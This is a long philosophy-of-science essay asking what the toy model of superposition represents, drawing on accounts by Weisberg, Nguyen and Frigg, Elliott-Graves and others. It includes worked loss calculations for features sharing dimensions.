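# What the toy model of superposition represents, by accounts of scientific representation

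## The toy model of superposition and the question of what a model is about

The toy model of superposition is a small artificial neural network. Its smallest version has four adjustable numbers, while a current language model has billions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues built it at Anthropic and Harvard for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) to find out whether a network can store more properties of its input than it has dimensions. They found that it can, and they call this superposition. The result matters to interpretability research, which studies how trained networks work internally, because superposition would explain why the individual parts of large networks are so hard to interpret.

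A four-number network trained on invented data is interesting mainly for what we can learn from it about other networks. That leaves open which networks it represents, and which of their properties. Philosophers of science have several competing accounts of what makes a model represent something, and these accounts do not all apply to the toy model in the same way.

### Neurons, directions and the suspicion of superposition

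A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. In most layers, it then applies a simple function to the sum. The relevant function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step to reduce a measure of error called the loss.

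For any one input, a layer of m neurons produces m activations, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional activation space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and a direction is any weighted combination of neurons, such as two parts of neuron 3 to one part of neuron 17. A network may carry information along a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron, and someone who inspects neurons one at a time will then miss that information or see only fragments of it.

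*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some are easy to interpret, such as those that respond to curves at a particular angle or to dog heads. Others, which the paper calls polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. One of these, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one, in a small language model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

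Olah and colleagues suspected superposition because of how InceptionV1 handles cars. In one layer, the network has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Because the network already had a clean car neuron, the mixing did not look like an accident. Olah and colleagues guessed that it saves neurons, and that a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

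Geometry makes the guess plausible. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Work in compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, also shows that a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a shorter one if most entries of the long list are zero.

Neurons can also be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a rotation is enough. If the feature directions are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes, each neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues consider a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one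 feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron.

We can't directly check whether a trained network represents more features than it has neurons, because nobody has a list of its features to count. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the features themselves.

### The network and its data

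For a real network, the word "feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, any property of the input that people can understand, or any property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. They wrote with the last definition in mind, and accordingly describe their data as the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron for each feature. In the toy model itself, a feature is simply one entry of the input vector x.

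The vector has n entries. Each entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. In the basic version, the entries are independent. The probability that an entry is not zero, 1−S, is its density, written p. Elhage and colleagues assume sparsity because most positions in a photograph contain no dog head, for example, and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King. But they call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and add that an exponential or power-law distribution would also have been natural.

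The network squeezes x into a vector h with only m entries, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction that feature i receives in the m-dimensional space, so h is the sum of the directions of all active features, each scaled by the feature's value. For the readout the network uses the same weights again. It measures how far h points along Wᵢ, adds a bias, applies the ReLU, and takes the result as its estimate of feature i. The loss is the squared error, with a weight for each feature:

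L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The experimenter sets the number Iᵢ, the importance of feature i, which fixes how much an error on that feature counts.

If two directions are not at right angles, the readout of one feature picks up part of the other. This error is interference. How it trades off against the gain from storing a feature is easiest to see in a version of the network without the final ReLU, for which the loss takes roughly this form:

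L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left-hand sum shrinks as more features get a direction of full length, while the right-hand sum grows as directions overlap. Without a ReLU, representing more than m features never lowers the total of the two sums, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis, the standard statistical method for compressing data, would.

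The ReLU makes much of the interference harmless. Suppose only one feature is active and its direction points away from that of another feature. The readout for the other feature is then negative, and the ReLU turns it into zero, which is the correct value. Negative interference therefore causes no error on inputs with a single active feature, and the sparser the data, the larger the share of such inputs among those with any active features. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference by pushing it below zero.

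### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is simple enough to work by hand. Two equally important features share one dimension in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and zero bias. The hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two readouts are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and the output (0.8, 0). The input (0, 0.5) gives h = −0.5 and the output (0, 0.5). Both outputs are exact. The input (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and the output (0.3, 0). Each entry is off by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

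In general, the error on each entry equals the smaller of the two values, so the total squared error is 2·min(x₁, x₂)². This total is zero unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². For two independent uniform values between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller one averages 1/6. The expected loss of the shared arrangement is therefore p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

The alternative is to give the whole dimension to one feature, with W = [1, 0]. The network then recovers x₁ exactly but has no information about x₂. Its best output for x₂ is a constant, set by the bias and equal to the mean, p/2. The loss is then the variance of x₂, which is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean: p/3 − p²/4. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, derive a general formula for the loss on an omitted feature, which gives the same expression for values uniform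 between 0 and 1.

Sharing has the lower error when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to 7p/12 < 1/3, or p < 4/7, about 0.57. At a density of 0.1, the error is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.031 with a dedicated dimension, roughly nine times as much. When both features are always active, sharing has the higher error, 0.333 against 0.083. Sharing does better at low densities because it causes error only when both features are active at once, whereas leaving a feature out causes error every time that feature appears.

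The figure of 4/7 comes from comparing only these two arrangements. At p = 4/7, raising the size of both weights in the shared arrangement from 1 to about 1.06 lowers its loss from 0.109 to 0.105, so the true boundary is somewhat above 4/7. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found a third arrangement. When features are dense and important, both weights can settle near 1/√2 with the same sign, and the network then outputs the average of the two values for both features. If the features are equally important, the expected loss is again p/3 − p²/4, the same as with a dedicated dimension, so this arrangement doesn't change the threshold.

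All this requires a nonlinear readout. Shi and colleagues note that as two features in one dimension become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variance of both, while the best linear readout recovers only half.

### What the larger versions do

Trained networks behave much as the hand calculation suggests. With five features of varying importance in two dimensions, a network trained on dense data keeps the two most important and drops the other three. A network trained on data with 80 per cent sparsity stores four features, in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90 per cent sparsity, the network stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

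Elhage and colleagues ran the main demonstration with n = 20 features and m = 5 dimensions, each feature having 0.7 times the importance of the one before. The model without a ReLU represented only the five most important features, whatever the sparsity. The ReLU model did the same on dense data. As sparsity increased, the less important features began to share dimensions in opposite pairs while the most important kept dimensions to themselves, and at high sparsity every feature was in superposition. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave essentially the same results.

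They also mapped the case of two features in one dimension. They held the importance of the first feature at 1, varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the density of both from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks and discarded the one with the highest loss. In one region of the map the network drops the second feature, in another it gives that feature the whole dimension, and in the third, where the features are sparse, it stores both in opposite directions. A map calculated from the losses of three fixed weightings, [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], shows the same sharp borders. The hand calculation above follows the line through such a map where the two features are equally important. Three features in two dimensions gave a similar result.

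Elhage and colleagues call these borders phase changes, by which they mean any discontinuous change, without the physicist's requirement of an infinitely large system. Even in this looser sense the term does not fit everywhere, since McGrath found that the best weights shift smoothly across part of the apparent border in the two-feature case. Guo and colleagues came closer to the physicist's sense by using 10,000 equally important features. In a narrow network, some of these features got a direction and the rest got almost none, although all were alike. As the researchers widened the network, the share of features with a direction rose continuously until, at a critical width, every feature had one.

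The most surprising result concerns geometry. With n = 400 equally important features and m = 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature receives:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. One might expect the scores to slide smoothly downwards as sparsity rises. They cluster at particular fractions instead, and each fraction belongs to a regular shape whose corners are the feature directions: 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism, a solid with eight corners. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electric charges that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues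 themselves thought this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and probably owed something to the peculiarities of their set-up.

Later work supports this caution. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real text. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding very common ones, and each input recorded which of these words occurred in a stretch of text. Unlike the entries of x in the basic toy model, the words are correlated. "December", for example, makes "Christmas" more likely. Interference between two such words can help, because a signal for one is evidence for the other. In narrow networks, and in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words, and the twelve months arranged in a circle. Elhage and colleagues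 had also tested small artificial groups of correlated features, and found that their networks placed correlated features at right angles where there was room and side by side where there was not. The regular shapes arise when features are independent of one another, and probably in few other cases.

All of these networks store features and give them back. None of them computes anything new. For that, Elhage and colleagues built a variant whose task is to output the absolute value of each entry, with inputs that range from −1 to 1 when they are not zero:

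h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Computing the absolute value of one feature takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 3 features and 6 neurons, the trained network used two neurons for each feature. With n = 100 features and only m = 40 neurons, the result depended on feature density. At densities of 1 and 0.3, every neuron represented a single feature. At 0.1 a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.001 all were highly polysemantic. Between those two densities, the same layer contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, as in InceptionV1.

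Unlike the toy model proper, this variant, the absolute-value network, bears on polysemantic neurons, because its hidden layer has a ReLU that singles out the neuron axes. The toy model has no ReLU on its hidden layer, so rotating all its directions together leaves the network's output unchanged. Its hidden axes are therefore arbitrary, and it makes no sense to ask whether a neuron on one of them is polysemantic.

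The basic results are solid. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each replicated parts of the work independently. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood added that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, so they may not carry over to networks that don't use the ReLU.

### Two senses of "represent"

Interpretability researchers and philosophers of science both use the word "represent", and they use it for different relations.

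When Elhage and colleagues write that a network represents five features in two dimensions, they mean that its activations carry information about its input. In the toy model, feature i is represented if the length of Wᵢ is close to 1 and not represented if it is close to 0. Shi and colleagues require more for superposition. They require that the directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated kind recover each feature to a stated accuracy. The experimenter can check either criterion by measurement because the features are known.

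A philosopher of science who asks what the toy model represents is asking about something outside it. In this sense, the network, its data and its loss together represent something, as a map represents a city. Measuring W cannot reveal what they represent. Someone could know every weight, and prove that each arrangement is the best possible, and still not know whether the result holds for a language model or was ever meant to. This is the sense of "represent" that matters when asking what the toy model is about. "Store" is a safer verb for the relation between a network and its own inputs.

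Nguyen and Frigg's *Scientific Representation* introduces the philosophical sense with the example of a ship. The owners of the liner SS Monterey find it too slow for the run from San Francisco to Honolulu via Los Angeles, and a shipbuilder has to work out how powerful a new engine must be. Guessing could be an expensive mistake, so the shipbuilder makes a small ship of the same shape, drags it through a towing tank at a known speed and measures the water's resistance. The shipbuilder wants this figure only to make a claim about the liner, which takes some knowledge of fluid mechanics because resistance does not simply scale with length.

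The small ship is the model and the liner is the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) defines a target as the part or aspect of the world that the representation is about. A target can be a single thing, such as this liner, or a type of thing, such as liners with this hull shape. Studying the model to learn about the target is surrogative reasoning, a term philosophers take from Chris Swoyer.

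Nguyen and Frigg distinguish the question of what makes something a model of its target from the question of what makes it an accurate one. A shipbuilder who has no plans of the liner might drag a barrel through the tank. The barrel would still be a model of the liner, though a poor one, and its inaccurate results would be mistakes about the liner. Some models have no target, such as the model of a ship that nobody ever builds. Measurements of the water's resistance to that model may be good, but there is no ship for them to be wrong about.

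The distinction affects what could count as evidence against the toy model. Suppose researchers search current language models thoroughly and find no pentagons or tetrahedra. If the toy model represents language models as having its geometry, it misrepresents them in that respect. If it has some other target, or none, the failed search is not evidence against it. Shipbuilders do not face this uncertainty, because they know which liner their model represents. Elhage and colleagues completely specified their network, data and loss. They offered the result as a useful proxy for real networks, but also wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize" to them.

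## What the toy model could be about

Elhage and colleagues come closest to naming a target late in their paper, where they call toy models "useful proxies" for studying the superposition they suspect in real neural networks. On this description, the target could be superposition, real networks, or only some of those networks, and other passages suggest further possibilities. Six candidates have some support in the text: one particular trained network, transformer language models as a class, trained neural networks in general, superposition as a phenomenon, an imagined larger network, and the toy network itself.

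Choosing among the possible targets is part of the scientific work. In *What is a Target System?*, Elliott-Graves (2020) treats specifying the target as a crucial step in modelling, and argues that doing it carefully helps scientists make fewer mistakes about complex systems.

### Real networks, one or many

The narrowest thing the toy model could be about is a single network such as InceptionV1, or one of its layers. InceptionV1 has a larger share of polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Elhage and colleagues use the toy model to suggest that this is because later layers detect rarer things, and rarer features are more likely to end up in superposition. But they did not build the toy model to match InceptionV1. They took neither the number of features nor their sparsity from a real network, and they list estimating feature sparsity and importance in real models as an open problem. So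 the toy model fits InceptionV1 only as it would fit any network whose features get rarer with depth.

The toy model is more plausibly about transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because much of the paper's motivation concerns them. Elhage and colleagues want to be able to show that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate. They think a complete list of its features would help, but superposition makes one hard to compile. The toy model, whose hidden axes are arbitrary, is an analogue of the transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. But Elhage and colleagues "also (and perhaps primarily)" want to understand layers with neurons, such as MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function to each neuron. The absolute-value network is the better stand-in for those layers. So m could correspond to the width of the residual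 stream or to the number of neurons in an MLP layer, which are different numbers in the same language model.

The paper makes two claims about neural networks in general, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that neural networks show the properties found in the toy models "in at least some regimes". Elhage and colleagues infer this from the fact that the toy models are simple ReLU networks. The argument is sound, but it doesn't use the toy model as a model. The toy networks are neural networks, so whatever they do, some neural networks do, just as one albino crow proves that some crows are white without representing other crows. The stronger claim is a hypothesis that the networks people use in practice are noisily simulating larger, sparser ones. The experiments did not examine networks used in practice, so for this claim the toy model does have to represent something beyond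 itself.

### Superposition wherever it occurs

A model can also be about a general phenomenon rather than particular systems. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) discuss Thomas Schelling's well-known model of segregation. Agents of two colours sit on a grid, and an agent moves to a free square if too few of its neighbours share its colour. The grid becomes segregated after a few rounds, even though the agents' preference is weak. The model describes Chicago badly, since it ignores income and lets everybody move at will. But Reutlinger and colleagues take its target to be racial segregation in general, and segregation in Chicago is only one instance of that.

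Elliott-Graves, in *What are General Models About?*, distinguishes models that are general because they apply to many particular systems from generic models, which scientists use to understand the underlying dynamics of a phenomenon rather than how it shows up in each system. The first use leads to claims about a class of systems, such as "Current language models store more features than they have dimensions." A language model without superposition would be a counterexample. The second use leads to claims about a phenomenon, such as "Superposition lowers the loss when features are sparse and the readout is nonlinear." The same language model would count against this claim only if its features were sparse and its readout nonlinear.

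Several passages suggest generic use. Elhage and colleagues offer a theory of when and why superposition occurs. They also noticed that many neurons in the absolute-value network have a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would think it responded to just one feature. Researchers had already found neurons like this in language models, and Elhage and colleagues took the match as a hint that toy models are "illuminating general phenomena". They also suggest that biological neural codes could all be compressed to some degree. Brains are not artificial networks, so the target in that passage can only be superposition as a general phenomenon.

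### The imagined larger network and the meaning of "feature"

Elhage and colleagues call the imagined network behind x, which has one neuron per feature, an "idealized, disentangled larger model". They say more explicitly of the absolute-value network that its input and output layers belong to the imagined network, while its hidden layer is the smaller network that a researcher would actually observe. On this reading, the parts of the toy model have different targets, since x represents a network that nobody has trained and h represents one that somebody might have trained. The whole model then represents a relation between the two networks, namely how well the small one can do what the large one does.

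Philosophers usually take targets to be parts of the world. *Representing nonactual targets* (2022) illustrates this with definitions from several authors. An imagined network is not part of the world. It may seem a less problematic target than phlogiston because engineers could perhaps build it one day, but whether they could depends on what a feature is.

Two of the paper's three working definitions of a feature have obvious problems. If any function of the input is a feature, "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are as much features as "cat" and "car", although they look like mixtures. If only properties humans can understand count, the definition excludes any chemical structure that AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, may have discovered but chemists don't yet understand. Elhage and colleagues therefore used the third definition, which refers to neurons in sufficiently large networks,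 though they call it slightly circular and warn against settling on a definition too early.

Under that definition, whether InceptionV1 has a given feature depends on what larger networks would do. Nobody has trained most of those networks, and the definition does not specify their architecture or data. The definition works for curve detectors, which researchers have found in many vision models. But the features that matter most here are those that researchers have only hypothesised or observed only in superposition, and Elhage and colleagues concede in a footnote that the definition is unhelpful for these.

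The definition also doesn't guarantee that any single network is large enough to give every feature its own neuron. It requires only that, for each feature, some network is large enough to give that feature one. Elhage and colleagues think that arbitrarily large networks can still have a large fraction of their features in superposition, and they often imagine infinitely many features whose importance approaches zero. If there are infinitely many features, no finite network has a neuron for each, so the network that x is supposed to stand for could not exist.

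This also affects the other candidates. Whether a language model uses superposition depends on how many features it has, and anyone who counts features by this definition is already making a claim about larger networks.

The paper also uses "feature" for two different things. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a LessWrong post, a philosopher observes that Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but sometimes for parts of the network, such as curve detectors. Philosophers call the property a representation's content and the internal part that carries it the vehicle. In the toy model, xᵢ would naturally be the content and Wᵢ the vehicle. But if x consists of a larger network's activations, its entries are vehicles too. Elhage and colleagues also describe x as simulating the "true underlying features" of a task, which suggests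 that it stands for properties of photographs or text. That reading avoids the impossible network but leaves open which of those properties are features.

### The toy network for its own sake

Elhage and colleagues began with cleanly interpretable neurons in larger models and found the toy models "surprisingly interesting in their own right". Because they made the features themselves, they describe superposition in these networks as the "ground truth" and not just a useful interpretation. They could also follow superposition during training. In a network with many equally important features, the fraction of a dimension that a feature receives jumped between values, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments.

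In one case the toy network is clearly a target. Elhage and colleagues call their loss calculation for two features in one dimension a "toy model of the toy model". The calculation represents the two-feature networks they had trained, so they could check it against those networks' results, and Tom McGrath could correct it by finding an arrangement it omits.

The toy network does not represent itself. Nguyen and Frigg remark that most things do not represent themselves, even though everything is similar to itself. Anyone who studies the network only for its own sake is studying something without a target.

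Elhage and colleagues did not study the toy model only for its own sake, as their criticism of one design shows. Before turning to the absolute-value network, they added a ReLU to the toy model's hidden layer but kept the original task, which did not require the extra ReLU. When they gave the hidden layer biases, the network learned positive ones, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. They considered this a significant flaw in the design. The criticism would be odd if the toy model were of purely intrinsic interest, but it makes sense if the hidden neurons have to stand for neurons that compute something.

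### What the authors expected to generalize

The paper moves between these candidates within a few lines of its summary of key results. The summary starts with what happens "in our toy models", lists superposition as a real, observed phenomenon, turns to neural networks in some regimes, and ends with doubt about real networks.

Elhage and colleagues are more definite near the end of the paper. They expect superposition and the difference between clean and polysemantic neurons to generalize to real networks, but they are much less certain about the geometry and the learning dynamics. They call this view an intuition, and the evidence they offer is that the toy models' predictions agree with four observations about polysemantic neurons in real networks.

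Elhage and colleagues tentatively linked superposition, with a "perhaps", to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. An attacker can exploit interference by changing many features slightly, so that the errors add up in the readout of another feature. In the toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, because there are good explanations that do not involve it.

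This ranking only makes sense if the target lies outside the toy network, because within that network the pentagons are as real as superposition. The ranking best suits generic use, where someone who wants to understand why superposition occurs can keep the trade-off between storage and interference and treat the pentagons as a by-product of independent, equally important features. For claims about language models as a class, the ranking is a prediction, and the paper's open questions include how realistic the toy models are and how anyone could tell.

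### Is it a toy model in the philosophers' sense?

Reutlinger and colleagues define toy models as extremely simple, strongly idealized models that refer to a target phenomenon. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, words the last condition as "said to refer to a target system in the world".

The network of Elhage and colleagues is simple, but we can't say how idealized it is until we know its target, because an idealization is an assumption that is false of the target. The network seems idealized because it leaves out attention and depth and treats features as independent and equally sparse. However, the independence assumption is false of English words but exactly true of the synthetic data in the basic toy model.

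The toy model most easily refers to superposition as a phenomenon, though the parallel with Schelling's model is imperfect. People could already see that cities were segregated before Schelling built his model. In 2022 researchers had seen polysemantic neurons, and they suspected superposition was a cause, but as far as Elhage and colleagues knew, nobody had unambiguously demonstrated it in a neural network. Their toy networks did. The model is therefore an instance of the phenomenon it refers to, and it would meet Reutlinger and colleagues' condition even if no language model used superposition. Sullivan's wording is harder to satisfy because it requires a system in the world, and "Toy Models of Superposition" names several without settling on one.

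Some philosophers think a model doesn't need a target. *Talk about toy models* uses the Kac ring, a simple model from statistical mechanics, to argue that toy models can serve important purposes without representing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes exploratory models, which can provide proofs of principle without a specific target. The first experiment on superposition fits that description well. If it had shown that networks cannot store more features than they have neurons, Elhage and colleagues would have dismissed the superposition hypothesis.

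A proof of principle shows only that something is possible. Reutlinger and colleagues distinguish toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory, such as a model of the Sun and one planet in Newtonian mechanics, from autonomous ones such as Schelling's, some of which show only how a phenomenon could arise. The toy model of superposition is autonomous, because Elhage and colleagues did not derive it from a well-confirmed theory of trained networks. They claim only a possibility when they write that superposition "may also occur in practice".

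### What a modeller's intention can settle

Perhaps the modellers could declare a target. The philosophers Callender and Cohen think a declaration is enough. On their view, a salt shaker represents Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does. Nguyen and Frigg object that the stipulation does not explain how anyone could learn about Madagascar from a salt shaker. If Elhage and colleagues had declared that the toy model represents GPT-3, readers would have known which network the claims were about, and so which network to test them against. Readers still would not have known what in GPT-3 corresponds to n or S, and the declaration could not have made the claims true.

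Even if the toy model's creators declared what it represents, later users could use it to represent something else. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of personal income that treats payments between people like collisions between gas molecules. Money is the agents' only attribute, yet the model reproduces the general shape of the income distribution in many economies. Economists can use the physics of gases this way whatever physicists meant it for. Prieto and colleagues similarly adapted the toy model to their Wikipedia data, where x stands for words and there is no imagined larger network.

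If each user's intention determined what a model represents, though, nobody could ever apply a model to the wrong thing. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant gives the example of someone who uses a map of Lisbon to find their way around Brussels. They are misusing the map, and their intention does not turn it into an inaccurate map of Brussels. Ruyant adds that intention is a poor way to determine that a model represents a kind, because no user can pick out every member of a kind at once. Language models are a kind, and many of them did not exist in 2022.

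Ruyant's solution is to look at norms of appropriate use. The Lotka–Volterra model represents predators and prey because scientists accept that use of it, whatever a particular user has in mind. Model makers can also set such norms themselves. Elhage and colleagues could have done so, but they named several targets and left open what to generalize. Anyone who uses the toy model today therefore has to say what it is about, and that choice also determines where it belongs in Michael Weisberg's classification of modelling.

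## Weisberg's kinds of modelling and where the toy model fits

In *Simulation and Similarity* (2013), Weisberg sorts modelling by what the modeller aims at: one specific system, a class of systems, a system that does not exist, or nothing outside the model. The toy model has something in common with all four kinds.

### Structure and construal

In *Modeling*, Weisberg (2016) describes a model as a structure together with an interpretation. The structure can be a physical object, a piece of mathematics or a computer program, and it isn't about anything by itself. An exponential curve could describe a growing population or a nuclear chain reaction, and only the modeller's decision makes it a model of one or the other.

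Weisberg calls the interpretation a construal and divides it into four parts. The assignment specifies what each part of the model stands for, and the intended scope specifies which parts to take seriously. The perfectly straight edges of Schelling's grid fall outside the scope because no city has them. The other two parts are standards of fit. Dynamical fidelity criteria specify how close the model's output must come to the target's behaviour, and representational fidelity criteria specify how closely the model's inner workings must match the causes at work in the target. Someone who applied Schelling's model to Philadelphia could demand a close match in everything, including what households prefer, or could ask only for a roughly similar pattern of segregation and not expect the preferences to be realistic.

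Elhage and colleagues never use the word construal, but their remarks add up to a partial one:

| Part of the toy model | What it stands for | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry xᵢ | A neuron of the imagined larger network, such as a curve detector or a detector for mentions of one famous person | Yes |
| Sparsity S | How rarely the feature occurs | Yes, though real features will not all be equally sparse |
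| Importance Iᵢ | How much the feature helps with the task, as a floppy-ear detector helps to tell dog breeds apart | Yes |
| Uniform values between 0 and 1 | Nothing in particular | No, the choice was arbitrary |
| Same weights for storage and readout | Nothing in particular; they leave no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature | Not stated |
| Final ReLU | The nonlinear function that a real network applies when it computes with its features | Yes |
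| Regular shapes | Possibly the arrangement of features in real networks | Doubtful |

Elhage and colleagues set a loose standard of fit, since they ask only that the toy models' predictions agree with observations of polysemantic neurons. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models, for example, are often extremely polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this layer may have to determine which meaning a word has, such as whether "die" is English, German, Dutch or Afrikaans. Each such meaning is rare, and the toy model predicts a lot of polysemanticity for rare features. This is a dynamical criterion, and a purely qualitative one, since they don't state how much polysemanticity would be too little. They set no representational criterion, so a real network could meet their standard for reasons unrelated to the toy model's mechanism.

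Weisberg also distinguishes a model from its description. An equation that leaves some values open describes many models. The equations for h and x′ leave n, m and S open, so they describe both the network with two features in one dimension and the one with 400 features in 30 dimensions. "The toy model" therefore names a family of models, and some results hold only for certain members. For example, five features form a pentagon in two dimensions but not in one.

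On Weisberg's account, modellers compare a model with a target, which they get by leaving out most of the detail of a real thing. Koch, in a review of *Simulation and Similarity*, objects that the modeller then constructs both sides of the comparison, so the target is itself a kind of model. The objection may not matter much for a ship or a bay, but it matters more for language models, because the target would have to include a list of features. Elhage and colleagues point out that anyone who tries to extract features from a trained network's activations has to decide how many to look for. A researcher who looks for more features than the network has dimensions may find that many partly because of that choice.

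### Aiming at one network

In target-directed modelling, the modeller has a specific system in mind. One of Weisberg's examples is a working model of San Francisco Bay, which the US Army Corps of Engineers built to find out what damming the bay would do. The engineers could measure the bay and check the model against it. Weisberg (2015), in *Response to critics*, discusses a criterion for such a check, by which the model shares the bay's Froude number if the two values differ by no more than 0.1. The Froude number relates the speed of flowing water to its depth and to gravity.

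The toy model comes closest to target-directed modelling when Elhage and colleagues use it to explain why InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. They did not build it from InceptionV1's data, but that alone would not disqualify it. Weisberg counts one use of Schelling's model as target-directed, although Schelling did not base the model on any city. Elliott-Graves reports that Weisberg compared the model's output with a census map of Philadelphia and noted that in both, 75 per cent of neighbours were of the same race.

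Elliott-Graves doubts that this is a legitimate use. The similar figures show that mild preferences could have segregated Philadelphia, but sociologists explain the segregation by decades of deliberate government policy. Until someone rules that out, the match is little evidence of what happened in the city. The explanation of InceptionV1 is open to the same doubt, because a rotation of the feature directions would also make neurons polysemantic, without any superposition.

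A target-directed use would also need numbers that nobody has. The case of two features in one dimension shows how much depends on them. Suppose feature 1 has density p₁ and importance 1, while feature 2 has density p₂ and importance r. If they share the dimension in opposite directions, errors occur only when both are active, and the expected loss is p₁p₂(1 + r)/6. If feature 1 gets the dimension to itself, the loss is r(p₂/3 − p₂²/4). When feature 2 is very rare, the p₂² term hardly counts, and sharing has the lower loss if

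p₁ < 2r/(1 + r)

For equally important features, the right-hand side is 1, so a rare feature can share a dimension with almost any other. If the rare feature is only a tenth as important, the right-hand side drops to about 0.18, and whether the network should store the rare feature then depends on how common the other feature is.

Feature densities in a language model probably differ enormously. Elhage and colleagues presume that mentions of some of their names make up far less than one in a million tokens, the words and word fragments the model processes. They guess that measuring the densities and importances of a real network's features would involve training networks of different sizes, or with different penalties, and inferring the values from the losses and how often neurons are active.

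Using the toy model to represent one particular network would have required naming the network and the layer, saying what counts as a feature there, and giving each feature a density and an importance. The word frequencies that Prieto and colleagues used would not work, because they describe Wikipedia and not the features of any particular language model.

### Aiming at networks in general

Weisberg's example of generalized modelling is the evolution of sex. Biologists disagree about why sexual reproduction evolved, and a model that answers the question should be "about sex itself" rather than about kangaroos or fungi. But sex does not exist apart from the organisms that reproduce sexually, so Weisberg treats the properties that all of them share as the target.

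Elhage and colleagues similarly gave their synthetic data properties they believed features have in general: they are mostly rare, they outnumber neurons, and some matter more than others. The model's target could then be whatever trained networks have in common.

But "Toy Models of Superposition" does not survey a range of networks to establish that they all have these properties. Its experiments on geometry also drop one of the properties by making every feature equally important, because that case is easier to reason about, even though superposition in real networks is, according to the paper, almost certainly not uniform. A generalized model would require specifying which networks belong to the class and giving evidence that they share the properties built into the data.

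Elliott-Graves objects to the category itself, because it combines general and generic use. The logistic growth model in ecology shows what general use looks like:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the size of a population, r is its maximum growth rate, and K is the largest number of organisms the environment can support. The population grows quickly at first and levels off as N approaches K. The biologists Reed and Pearl showed that the same curve fitted the human populations of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, and a laboratory population of fruit flies. Each population is a separate target, so "generalized target" is only shorthand for the list of these populations.

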